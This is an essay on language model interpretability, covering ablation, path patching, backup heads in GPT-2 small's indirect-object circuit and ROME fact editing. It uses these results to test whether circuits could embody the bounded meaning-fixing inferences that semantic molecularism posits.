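# Component reuse, self-repair and redundancy in language model circuits, and what they mean for semantic molecularism

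## Molecularism about meaning, and what a circuit in a language model is

Semantic molecularism is the view in the philosophy of language that a comparatively small set of a word's inferential connections fixes its meaning. On this view, someone who uses "kill" must be ready to infer that the victim died, but need not hold any particular opinion about poisons or prisons. In mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that examines the internal parts of trained networks to find out how they compute their outputs, a circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers say carries out a given task. Several experiments give reasons to doubt that a circuit in a language model is the physical form of a molecularist's set of inferences, although both are small, bounded sets picked out of a larger network. Whether the experiments also give reasons to doubt molecularism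 is a separate question.

### Atomism, molecularism and holism

Philosophers disagree about how far the meaning of one word depends on other words. An atomist holds that "kill" has its meaning independently of every other word, perhaps through some causal link between the word and actual killings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) illustrates molecularism with the view that the meaning of "kill" depends on "cause" and "die" and on little else. A holist holds that the meanings of all the words in a language depend on one another, so that changing one changes the rest.

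A competent speaker will infer from "Brutus killed Caesar" that Caesar died and that Brutus caused his death. Many speakers will also infer that Brutus committed a crime, that he had a weapon and that Caesar had enemies. For the molecularist, only the first two inferences belong to the meaning of "kill". The others are collateral beliefs, which a speaker can give up, or never have held, and still mean the same thing by the word. The philosopher Ned Block draws the same contrast with "bachelor" in *Holism* (1998). The inference to "unmarried" seems to be part of the word's meaning, but the inference some people make to "dislikes commitment" does not. His clearest example is "and", because a molecularist can say that two rules fix its meaning: from "p and q" infer each half, and from the two halves infer "p and q". I will call such a bounded set of meaning-fixing inferences an inference cluster.

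The middle position is attractive because both extremes have problems. The atomist's causal links may explain the meaning of "cat", but it is hard to see what link would give "unless" or "quickly" its meaning. Holism has trouble explaining ordinary disagreement. If every inference a person makes with "dog" helps to fix what she means by it, then someone who stops believing that dogs are good pets has changed what she means by the word, and there is no single claim that she used to accept and now rejects. For the same reason, two people with different beliefs about dogs could not strictly disagree about them. The molecularist keeps the link between meaning and inference but limits the relevant inferences to a set small enough for people with different opinions to share.

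It is hard to keep the set small, because "squirrel" connects to "animal", "animal" to "koala" and "koala" to "Australia", and chains like this link every word to every other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the holist's argument as two premises: some of an expression's inferential properties must be part of its meaning, and if some are, then all are. Atomists usually reject the first premise and molecularists the second. To reject the second, molecularists need a principled distinction between inferences that fix a word's meaning and inferences that belong to collateral belief. Many philosophers since Quine have doubted that anyone can draw this distinction.

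Some writing about language models uses "molecularism" in another sense. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, follows Michael Dummett and Robert Brandom in using it for the view that sentences, not words, are the basic units of meaning. He argues that this view still leads to holism, because understanding a word requires a range of sentences, those sentences contain other words, and each of those words requires its own range. The worry that dependence spreads from word to word is much the same, but here "molecularism" always refers to a different thesis, about which inferences fix the meaning of a word.

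### How a transformer computes its output

The vast majority of current large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well that token would continue the text. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part. The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that a head's work separates into two operations, which determine what positions the head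 reads from and what it copies from them. The MLP processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger space, applies a non-linear function, and shrinks the result back. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers have studied heavily because it is small, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

Heads and MLPs do not hand their results along a chain from one to the next. Each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, which every later component can read. For a given position in the text, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the sum as

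$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

where $z^{l}$ is the stream after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is what the attention heads of that layer add, and $m^{l}$ is what the MLP adds. After the last layer the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get the logits. Since the stream is a sum, the logit of any one token is a sum too, provided one holds the rescaling fixed. A researcher can therefore ask how many points of the score for "baseball" came from a particular head.

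The same design makes it hard to draw boundaries around circuits. The residual stream does no processing of its own, and as Elhage and colleagues point out, whatever a component writes into it stays there until a later component deletes it. A head in layer 2 can therefore affect a head in layer 11 directly. Components can avoid interfering with each other by writing to different dimensions of the stream, but the architecture does not require this. The architecture also does not separate any group of heads from the rest, so any boundary a circuit has must come from what the components learned to do in training.

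### What a circuit is

The nodes of a model's computational graph are its components, the parts on which a researcher can intervene separately. An edge joins two components when the output of one can feed into the other. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. More recent definitions specify what "responsible" means. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a circuit as a small directed subgraph whose values suffice, under specified interventions, to reproduce the behaviour. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines it as a sparse set of edges that preserves the behaviour up to a stated tolerance when every other edge is replaced with a fixed baseline, typically zero.

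Whether a set of components counts as a circuit depends partly on what the experimenter does to the rest of the model, how much of the behaviour the set must preserve, and what counts as a component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines the same set of models at two levels. The models have between 234 and 1,188 components if the components are heads and whole MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if they are individual neurons inside the MLPs. A tenth of 234 components is about two dozen, but a tenth of 229,376 neurons is about 23,000, so a circuit can be a small share of the model and still be too large for a person to survey.

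Some researchers use features as nodes instead, because single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that one can interpret as standing for something, such as a city or grammatical number.

### Ablation, and two ways of measuring an effect

To find out what a component does, researchers ablate it, which means they replace its output and see what changes. They use three kinds of replacement.

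In zero ablation, the researcher overwrites a component's output with zeros. This is simple, but Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may depend on the component's average output as a constant background, and removing it can cause damage unrelated to the task. They also found the results noisy in practice.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over some set of texts. This removes whatever varies across the texts and keeps whatever is constant. If a head's output encodes which name occurred at a certain place, the average still encodes that a name occurred there, but not which one. The choice of texts therefore matters. Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one of two names occurs twice. They took their averages over sentences with three unrelated names, because averaging over the original sentences would have kept the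 information that a name was repeated, which was part of what they wanted to remove.

Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with the value it had on a different input, so the result depends on how the two inputs differ. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of a pair of prompts whose answers are Angela Merkel and Joe Biden. Swapping activations between them will reveal components that distinguish Merkel from Biden but miss components that register only that the answer is a political leader, since these do the same thing on both prompts. This is a limitation for a philosopher who hopes to read meanings off a circuit, because the two prompts may share the general part of what a word conveys.

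These choices concern only the replacement value. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists five others that experimenters have to make, including the level of detail and the positions in the text. Another of the five is whether to ablate the circuit itself, which tests whether the model needs it, or everything outside it, which tests whether the circuit suffices for the task.

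Researchers also measure an ablation's effect in two ways. A component's direct effect is what it contributes to the output without passing through later components. Its total effect is how much the output changes when the component is ablated and everything downstream can respond. The numbers in the following example are invented, but the prompt, "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", comes from the dataset that McGrath and colleagues used. The right continuation is "baseball". Suppose the logit for "baseball" is 10, the sum of contributions from four sources. Head B is in a later layer than head A and can use A's output.

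| Contribution to the logit for "baseball" | Intact model | A's output subtracted at the very end | A ablated, B weakens | A ablated, B strengthens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Head A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head B | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Everything else | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Logit | 10 | 6 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Fall from the intact model | – | 4 (direct effect) | 5.5 (total effect) | 1 (total effect) |

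To measure the direct effect, we run the model as usual and subtract A's 4 points from the sum only at the end, when the change can no longer affect other components. The logit falls to 6. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes this procedure as subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and adding the ablated output in its place. To measure the total effect, we replace A's output where it occurs and let the later layers compute from the altered stream. If B's contribution depends on A's output, it shrinks as well, and the total effect is 5.5. If B contributes more in A's absence, the total effect is only 1. The indirect effect, which runs through other components, is the total effect minus the direct effect, or 1.5 points in the first case and −3 in the second.

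McGrath and colleagues explain why one would expect the total effect of ablating a component to be at least as large as the direct effect. The ablation removes the component's own contribution and may also break other components that depended on it. In the last column of the table, the total effect is smaller than the direct effect because a later component makes up for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Head A is then by far the largest contributor when measured by direct effect, but close to dispensable when measured by total effect.

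### What an inference cluster would demand of a circuit

A language model does something that at least resembles inference. Given a text in which Brutus killed Caesar, it will score "dead" far above "asleep" as a description of Caesar. If the same small set of components produced this transition for every killer and victim, we could locate the link from "kill" to "die" in those components, and the model's information about weapons and crimes elsewhere. The molecularist's line between the inferences that constitute a word's meaning and those that don't would then have a physical counterpart.

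The closest philosophical work leaves this possibility open. Jumbly Grindrod had earlier argued that language models embody a form of holism, since they represent a word by its closeness to other words and not by any tie to the world. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), he asks whether the discovery of millions of interpretable features undermines that view, because word meanings might turn out to be combinations of features ("king" as masculine, royal, leader and so on). He concludes that the holist picture survives provided the features are countable. But he mainly discusses features, and whether a word has a bounded set of inferences behind it is more naturally a question about circuits, which connect inputs to outputs.

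To serve as the physical basis of an inference cluster, a circuit would have to meet three requirements:

- It needs a boundary of its own. There has to be a fact about which components belong to it, and they have to differ from the components that serve unrelated tasks.
- The boundary has to hold under intervention. When a researcher ablates part of the circuit, its work should not simply pass to components that were supposed to lie outside.
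- It needs enough coverage to explain the behaviour. Run without the rest of the model, the circuit should do most of what the whole model does on the task.

This formulation of the demand is this reference's own. The closest published criteria are the four properties by which Li and Subramani judge circuits. A circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour alone, which is close to coverage. It is necessary, on their measure, if ablating it hurts performance more than ablating a random set of the same size and make-up. It is consistent if mostly the same components recur across examples of the task, and specific if ablating it damages its own task more than ablating another task's circuit would. Consistency and specificity together come close to the requirement that a circuit have a boundary of its own. None of the four quite captures the requirement that this boundary hold under intervention,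 since a set of components can be necessary on this measure even if other components partly compensate for its ablation.

The experiments do not bear directly on the meaning of "kill". Li and Subramani's tasks, which are fairly typical, include addition, Boolean logic, picking the right name out of a sentence and answering school science questions, none of which plausibly fixes the meaning of a word. But the experiments do show how a transformer's computation is organised, and so whether we should expect to find bounded, separable mechanisms in it. If circuits fail one of the requirements, a molecularist can no longer point to them as inference clusters. Molecularism itself is in trouble only if each inference cluster must have its own separate mechanism. Since molecularism is defined in terms of inferences, not mechanisms, it does not obviously require this.

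## A test for whether a component carries an inference: causal common factors and edited facts

A molecularist who identifies a circuit as an inference cluster needs a way to tell whether the mechanism embodies a semantic rule or only produces behaviour that fits the rule. Philosophers of language worked on this problem for human speakers in the 1980s. W. V. Quine had raised it in 1970 against Noam Chomsky, who explained people's speech by grammatical rules that they know but cannot state. The philosopher Céline Budding recounts in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) that Quine pointed out that many different sets of rules describe the same behaviour equally well. If the speaker represents none of them explicitly, it is unclear what would make one set the one that guides her, while the others merely fit her behaviour.

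Gareth Evans proposed an answer in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), and Martin Davies developed it. They suggested looking at what a competent speaker says and also at what happens when she learns, forgets or changes her mind.

### Evans's toy language

Evans imagines a language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Every sentence combines one predicate with one name, so the language has 100 sentences. If "a" refers to John and "F" applies to bald things, "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald.

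Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, sets out two theories of this language. T1 is a list of 100 clauses, one for each sentence. T2 has 21 axioms. Ten give the reference of the names, ten give the conditions under which the predicates apply, and the last states that a sentence is true if the predicate applies to the thing named. Both theories assign the same meanings to all 100 sentences, so a speaker who understands them all conforms to both. We can't tell the theories apart by asking her what the sentences mean, which is Quine's problem on a small scale.

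Evans thinks the theories imply different things about the speaker's internal states. He holds that she tacitly knows that "a" refers to John if she has a certain disposition: whenever she hears "a" with a predicate she understands, she takes the utterance to be true if and only if the predicate applies to John. He uses "disposition" in what he calls a full-blooded sense, on which some underlying state causes the whole pattern of responses. T1 therefore implies that the speaker has 100 such states, while T2 implies that she has 20, one for each word. On T2, two states explain her response to any given sentence, and each state helps explain her responses to ten sentences.

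If disease destroys the state for "a", a speaker with one state per word loses the ten sentences containing "a", such as "Fa" and "Ga", and keeps the other 90. If she loses the state for "F" too, the total loss is 19 sentences rather than 20, because "Fa" contains both words. A speaker who memorised the list loses sentences one at a time. She could lose exactly the ten containing "a" by chance, but only 20 of the roughly 17 trillion ways to lose ten of the 100 sentences remove all ten that share a word. Learning provides the same kind of evidence. A speaker who has met "Ga" and "Fb" can understand "Fa" on first hearing if she has a state for each word, but not if she memorises sentences.

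Evans did not regard these states as beliefs. A person who believes that a food is poisonous may avoid it, warn her family or serve it to an enemy, depending on what else she wants and believes, whereas a rat that has learned to avoid the food only avoids it. The speaker's state for "a" is more like the rat's, because it only helps her interpret sentences containing "a". This makes the test easier to apply to language models, because it doesn't require settling first whether a model believes anything.

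Evans's axioms concern reference, but his test extends easily to the inferences that interest the molecularist. With ten killers and ten victims, there are 100 transitions from "x killed y" to "y died" (assuming nobody appears on both lists). If one mechanism mediates them all, destroying it should remove all 100 together. A system that had memorised each pair would lose them one at a time.

Wright agrees that such data would be significant but doubts that they favour T2. One could keep the list T1 and add a remark about causes, for instance that a single neural state takes part in the speaker's handling of every sentence containing "a". That would explain the pattern of loss without any axiom about what "a" refers to. Wright also notices that T2 has 21 axioms while Evans posits only 20 states. The axiom for combining names with predicates has no state of its own, although T2 can derive nothing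 without it. According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a blog post on this debate, Alexander Miller has replied to the complaint about semantics by arguing that if the constraints on a theory make it yield the right meanings, it is a theory of meaning, whatever else it describes. That may justify the theorist's use of the word "meaning", but the difficulty remains for someone who starts from the mechanism, because a pattern of loss shows only that several transitions share a cause.

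### Davies's three constraints

Davies extended the idea to artificial neural networks in *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks* (1990). He places tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A system with explicit knowledge stores a statement of the rule and consults it. A system that merely conforms behaves as the rule requires, for whatever reason. Budding's example is a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs, whose answers fit a rule about ears and a rule about pupils equally well. A system with tacit knowledge has an internal structure that corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour, but it stores no statement of the rule.

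Davies lays down three constraints on tacit knowledge:

- **Semantic description.** The system's input and output states must represent something. A language model takes in text and puts out text, so Budding thinks it reasonable to grant this one.
- **Causal systematicity.** Take a group of input–output transitions that share a pattern, such as the ten sentences containing "a". The system must contain one mechanism, a causal common factor, that mediates all of them. A process is causally systematic only relative to a pattern, and the same process may be systematic relative to one pattern and not another.
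- **Syntactic structure.** Inputs that share the pattern must also share a physical property that determines which mechanism processes them. For a speaker of the toy language, the sound of "a" could do this. The term has nothing to do with grammar here.

Davies denied that networks with distributed representations meet the constraint of syntactic structure. Such a network represents an item by a pattern of activity over many units that changes with context. Budding illustrates this with "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the two phrases produce different patterns, no single property belongs to every input that mentions coffee. Different inputs may then engage different mechanisms, and the network lacks the common factor that causal systematicity requires.

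Davies also saw that the loss test can credit a speaker with a rule she does not have. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* retells a case in which a speaker has memorised all 100 sentences and stores them in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two kinds of nutrient feed the cells, and when one supply fails, the cells that depend on it fail together. Suppose, for example, that one kind flows along the rows and the other down the columns. If the row for "a" loses its supply, she forgets all ten sentences containing "a", as if she had lost knowledge of a name. But her memory is still a list, and Davies thinks the test goes wrong because the causal structure is not sensitive to the information stored in the cells.

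He therefore added a test of revision. Suppose the speaker discovers that "a" refers to Jim, not John. If she has a state for "a", one change corrects her understanding of all ten sentences, whereas with a list she must correct ten entries, no matter what nutrients they depend on. This is a better test, but according to the blog post, someone might devise a nutrient story for revision too, in which some mechanism indifferent to content makes the entries change together. To rule this out, Davies would need to explain what makes a causal process informational, and according to the post he has not done so.

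### A name with a backup state

The loss test can also fail in the other direction, by missing a rule that the speaker knows.

In the simple case, a speaker has 20 states, one for each word, and state A links "a" to John. When an experimenter destroys A, the speaker no longer understands any of the ten sentences containing "a". He does the same for each of the other words, restoring the previous state each time, and she always stops understanding the ten sentences containing that word. He correctly concludes that she has a separate state for every word.

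Suppose a second speaker has the same 20 states and one more, A′, which also links "a" to John but takes over only when A fails. Nobody could tell the two speakers apart in ordinary conversation, and both use A to understand all ten sentences containing "a". But when the experimenter destroys A in the second speaker, she still understands all ten. Each of the other 19 words has a state whose destruction makes her lose ten sentences, while "a" seems to have none. She knew what "a" refers to because of A before the damage, and she knows it because of A′ afterwards, so the experimenter would be wrong to conclude that A was idle or that she understands sentences with "a" in some unsystematic way.

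| Speaker | Damage to one part | Learning that "a" refers to Jim | Has a rule for "a"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state for "a" | Loses all ten sentences | One change corrects all ten | Yes |
| Memorised list | Loses one sentence | Needs ten changes | No |
| Memorised list with shared nutrients | Loses all ten when the supply for "a" fails | Needs ten changes | No |
| State for "a" with a backup | Loses no sentences | One change corrects all ten while A works | Yes |

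The experimenter would get the right answer if he destroyed A and A′ together, because all ten sentences would then be lost together, but he would have to know which states to pair. The second speaker has 21 states, so there are 210 pairs, which he could test in an afternoon. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, and nothing guarantees that a head has only one backup.

Revision also becomes less reliable. If learning that "a" refers to Jim updates A but not A′, the speaker gets all ten sentences right until A fails, and then goes back to talking about John. So changing the behaviour throughout a pattern does not show that the old information is gone.

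A behaviour can also survive when the rule behind it has not. Suppose that A′ is only a memorised list of the ten sentences containing "a". If A is destroyed, the speaker can still do everything she could do before. But if she then learns an eleventh predicate, K, she will not understand "Ka", whereas she would have understood it with A intact or with a second genuine state for the name. An experimenter who finds that a system copes with damage therefore has to test it on new cases before deciding what has taken over.

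Evans's wording requires 20 states, one per word, so it excludes the speaker with a genuine backup. We could accommodate her by counting A and A′ as one state with two parts. The ten sentences would then have a causal common factor, but it would be larger than the part that was active when the experimenter first looked. We could also let several states correspond to one axiom, as Wright's proposal allows. He compares a theory of meaning to a program for how a pigeon finds its way home. The theorist works out what information a homing device would have to process, and scientists then find out how the bird embodies the program. Wright sees no a priori reason why the axioms should match neural states one to one.

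Either solution seems acceptable, and on both the speaker knows the rule. But she has no small part that carries the rule alone and whose removal would take the rule away. McGrath and colleagues measured roughly this kind of compensation in a language model. A circuit can therefore fail the requirement that its boundary hold under intervention while the model as a whole still has a mechanism for the inference.

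### Editing facts in GPT-J

Budding argues that Davies's verdict on networks does not apply to transformers. She keeps his requirements of semantic description and causal systematicity but weakens the requirement of syntactic structure. On her version, the model need only map inputs with similar meanings to nearby regions of its vector space, even if they share no identical property, because nearness can lead it to process them in the same way. She attributes this mapping to the embedding layer, which turns words into vectors.

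Budding could make a stronger claim about repeated words. A transformer starts with the same embedding for the token "coffee" wherever it occurs, and the surrounding words change the vector only from the first attention layer onwards. So "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" share a property of the kind Davies wanted at the input. Paraphrases that use different words do not, and Budding needs the weaker constraint for these. That constraint does not guarantee a common mechanism, because a non-linear function can process two nearby vectors quite differently. Experiments are needed to show whether similar inputs actually go through the same mechanism.

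Her evidence comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who looked for where GPT-J, an early large language model, stores facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), they began with causal tracing, which is roughly ablation in reverse. They corrupted the model's activations until it no longer completed "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Paris". Then they restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought the right answer back. They found that the MLPs in the middle layers were important.

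Meng and colleagues suggested that these MLPs work as key–value stores. The key is a vector that stands for the subject, such as the Space Needle, and the value is a vector that encodes properties of the subject, such as the city it is in. If this is right, replacing the value should change the fact. Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), makes such a replacement at the last token of the subject, which here is "Tower". A simplified version shows the principle. Let the matrix $W$ turn a key $k$ into the value $Wk$. To make the Eiffel Tower's key $k^{*}$ produce a new value $v^{*}$ that leads to "Rome", one can change the matrix to

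$$W' = W + \frac{(v^{*} - Wk^{*})\,k^{*\top}}{k^{*\top}k^{*}}$$

Multiplying out gives $W'k^{*} = v^{*}$, as required. For any other key $k$, the value shifts by the same correction, $v^{*} - Wk^{*}$, multiplied by $k^{*\top}k / k^{*\top}k^{*}$, which measures how much $k$ overlaps with $k^{*}$. If a paraphrase produces almost the same key, its value shifts by almost the whole correction. If a subject's key is at right angles to $k^{*}$, its value doesn't change. The key therefore plays the role of Davies's syntactic property, because it determines which inputs the stored value affects, except that overlap comes in degrees.

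Meng and colleagues measured how well the new fact carries over to other prompts with the same meaning (generalisation) and how well the edit leaves unrelated facts unchanged (specificity). A network that was causally systematic for every input would score 100 per cent on both. Budding describes the generalisation scores as high and the specificity scores as relatively high, but both fall short of 100. She also gives an example that goes beyond paraphrase, in which a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin wrote that a person walking to the tower passes the Brandenburg Gate.

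This kind of edit is closer to Davies's test of revision than to Evans's test of loss. A model that had memorised each prompt separately would have changed its answer to only one of them. The results therefore count against pure memorisation. They also at least partly answer Quine, because two networks that behaved identically before the edit would differ after it. Budding calls the evidence compelling but preliminary. She suggests that the scores may be imperfect because some edits missed the causal common factor, or because the factors lack clean boundaries, since the same units in distributed networks take part in many processes.

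In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues replicated the editing work and found that edits at other locations were about as effective as edits at the original ones. They concluded that the place where causal tracing locates a fact is not always the best place to edit it. Budding infers that tracing may not reliably locate the causal common factor.

This has several possible explanations, and they do not all have the same consequences for Davies's test. The transitions may pass through a series of shared stages, so that changing any one stage changes all the answers. In the toy language, altering A itself would have the same effect as altering the pathway through which A affects speech. Alternatively, several layers may each hold some of the information. Budding raises this possibility, warning that networks are often redundant, with different layers doing similar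 work, and that a common factor may be spread over more layers than tracing reveals. On both explanations, the model has a common factor that is not confined to one layer.

The remaining, less favourable explanation is that an editor can perhaps use a layer that never stored the fact to override the layers that did, since every MLP adds its output to the residual stream. The answers would still change together, but only because of the signal the editor added. This resembles the nutrient story for revision that the blog post asked about. It suggests that a successful edit shows only that a component can control a set of answers, not that it was responsible for them before the edit. Evidence from tracing and editing would support each other if both picked out the same places, but Hase and colleagues found that they often need not.

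Budding thinks it reasonable to assume that newer models acquire tacit knowledge too, given how much better they perform. But better performance is not enough to show that they do, because Davies's account was meant to distinguish between systems that perform equally well.

### Reuse within a pattern and across patterns

Davies's test requires a component to do the same work repeatedly. State A counts as a state for "a" because it takes part in ten sentences, and the speaker with a memorised list fails because nothing in her memory takes part in more than one. So finding one component active on many inputs is not by itself an objection to reading it as the carrier of a rule. If the model needed new components for each new killer and victim, it would have no mechanism for the inference from "kill" to "die".

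Reuse could be an objection only where the inputs have no relevant pattern in common, and Davies and Budding seem to set different conditions for such cases. In the passage that Budding quotes, Davies asks for one mechanism that mediates all the transitions of a given type. Budding adds that the mechanism should take part in no other transitions. Suppose that state A also helped the speaker to keep her balance. If A were destroyed, she would lose her balance as well as the ten sentences, but she would still lose all ten together, and one change to what A links "a" to would still correct them all. She would therefore meet Davies's condition but not Budding's. Davies's condition looks like the right one for deciding whether she knows the rule, but Budding's is closer to what a molecularist needs to draw a boundary round a circuit and call it the inference cluster for one word.

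How broadly one defines the pattern also matters. If the combining axiom of T2 had a state of its own, that state would take part in all 100 sentences. An experimenter who treated each predicate as a separate task would find it used in ten tasks and might call it unspecific, although it would be specific to what all the sentences have in common. Before counting a shared component against a circuit, one therefore has to check whether the two tasks are instances of a more general one.

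An inference can pass the test without being part of a word's meaning. Suppose that one mechanism in a model mediates every transition from "x killed y" to "y died", and that another mediates every transition from "x killed y" to "x committed a crime". Both mechanisms are causal common factors, but only the first inference belongs in the molecularist's cluster for "kill". Similarly, the location of the Eiffel Tower, one of the facts that Meng and colleagues edited, is clearly collateral information. If such facts have causal common factors too, the molecularist will need another way to distinguish meaning from collateral belief.

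## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small and its backup heads

GPT-2 small has something much like the speaker's backup state for "a". In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced the answer to a few attention heads, but when they knocked those heads out to check that they had missed nothing, the model still gave the right answer.

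### The task and the proposed procedure

The natural continuation is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so Wang and colleagues called the task indirect object identification. They built their sentences from 15 templates, 100 first names and 20 common words for places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated one. Across 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, equivalent to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the repeated one, and the model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of them. This measure ignores every word except the two names, and the right name's average probability among all possible next words was only 49 per cent.

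A simple way to solve the task is to find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John), discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 attention heads carry out this procedure, and they sort the heads into seven classes. In their notation, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with layers and heads both numbered from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role in the sample sentence |
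|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and write its position |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went", which also registers the repetition |
| Inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", read from the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
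| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little until the name movers are gone |

The name movers copy whichever earlier name they attend to. They attend mostly to "Mary" because the inhibition heads reduce their attention to "John", so no step in this sequence selects "Mary" for being the recipient. The negative heads lower the model's preference for the right answer, but not enough to change its prediction. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads hedge the model's predictions, which would limit the training penalty for confident mistakes.

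The circuit's 26 heads are 18 per cent of the 144 in the model. Wang and colleagues count each head separately at each position in the text, which makes the circuit 1.1 per cent of the total.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, looking first for the heads that affect the output directly, then for the heads that affect those, and so on. Ablating an early head changes everything that depends on it, so ordinary ablation can't separate these stages. They introduced path patching to do this. It changes what one head (the sender) passes to a chosen later part of the model (the receiver) and leaves the other routes unchanged.

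The method compares the original sentence with one of the three-name sentences that they also used for mean ablation, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Laura gave a drink to". With no repeated name, this second sentence lacks the information that the task requires. The procedure then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on both sentences and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on the original again, with the sender's output replaced by its value from the second sentence and every other head frozen at its original value. Record the input that the receiver would now get.
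3. Run it on the original once more, giving the receiver the recorded input and letting everything after the receiver respond normally. Measure how far the logit difference moves.

If the receiver is the final state of the residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits. This is slightly broader than the direct effect defined earlier, because the MLPs can change in step 2. It includes routes from the sender to the output through MLPs, but not routes through other heads.

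Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues extended path patching to any set of paths in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023). They also warn that findings about which parts matter on one dataset generally do not transfer to another. The dataset used for the indirect-object circuit was built from 15 templates.

### Tracing the answer back

Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large direct effect on the logit difference. Patching any of the three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) lowered it a lot, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. On average, the name movers gave 59 per cent of their attention to the right name. To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. In over 95 per cent of cases, that name was among the five tokens the name mover promoted most, compared with under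 20 per cent for an average head.

The next round of path patching led to the four inhibition heads, which change what the name movers look for. Their output could work in two ways. It could carry the identity of the repeated name ("avoid John") or its position ("avoid the name at that place"). Wang and colleagues separated the two by replacing the heads' output with output from altered sentences. When the altered sentences had random names in the same places, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When they kept the repeated name but swapped the positions of the first two names, it fell to −0.99, so the model now preferred the wrong name. Reversing both signals gave −3.16. They found that a sum approximates the results well:

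$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the position signal is the original and −1 if it is reversed, and $t$ is 1 if the identity signal is the original, 0 if it is random and −1 if it is reversed. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the identity signal.

This bears on Davies's test, because a signal about a name's position can be the same whatever the name is. The 100 names allow 9,900 ordered pairs of giver and receiver, and a model that had memorised pairs would not need such a signal. The position signal seems a good candidate for part of a causal common factor, at least within these templates. Wang and colleagues traced it to the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering the position information in those heads' output had at least 88 per cent of the effect of altering it in the inhibition heads. There is less evidence about how these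 earlier heads work, and Wang and colleagues say they left out some checks for lack of time.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, reproduced the circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium and found that the model also uses most of its heads in a second task, about coloured objects. Unlike in GPT-2 small, the negative head in GPT-2 medium attends only to the second "John" and lowers the score of "John", so it helps the model instead of hedging.

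### Knocking out the name movers

Most classes had several heads doing similar work, so Wang and colleagues checked for further copies of the name movers by knocking out all three at once with mean ablation. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, even though these heads had the largest positive direct effects on it.

They then repeated the path patching with the name movers still knocked out. Some heads whose direct effects had been slightly positive were now the main contributors. The negative heads lowered the score less than before, and 10.7 now raised it. Both changes helped keep the score up.

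Wang and colleagues named eight of the helpers backup name movers. They say they chose the number arbitrarily, keeping the heads that had an effect of more than 2 per cent and did not already belong to another class. This rule excluded some inhibition heads that also contributed directly after the knockout. In the intact model, four of the eight behave much like name movers, and two attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first occurrence of the repeated name and promotes that name, which is the wrong answer. Head 9.7 attends to the second occurrence and writes against the name.

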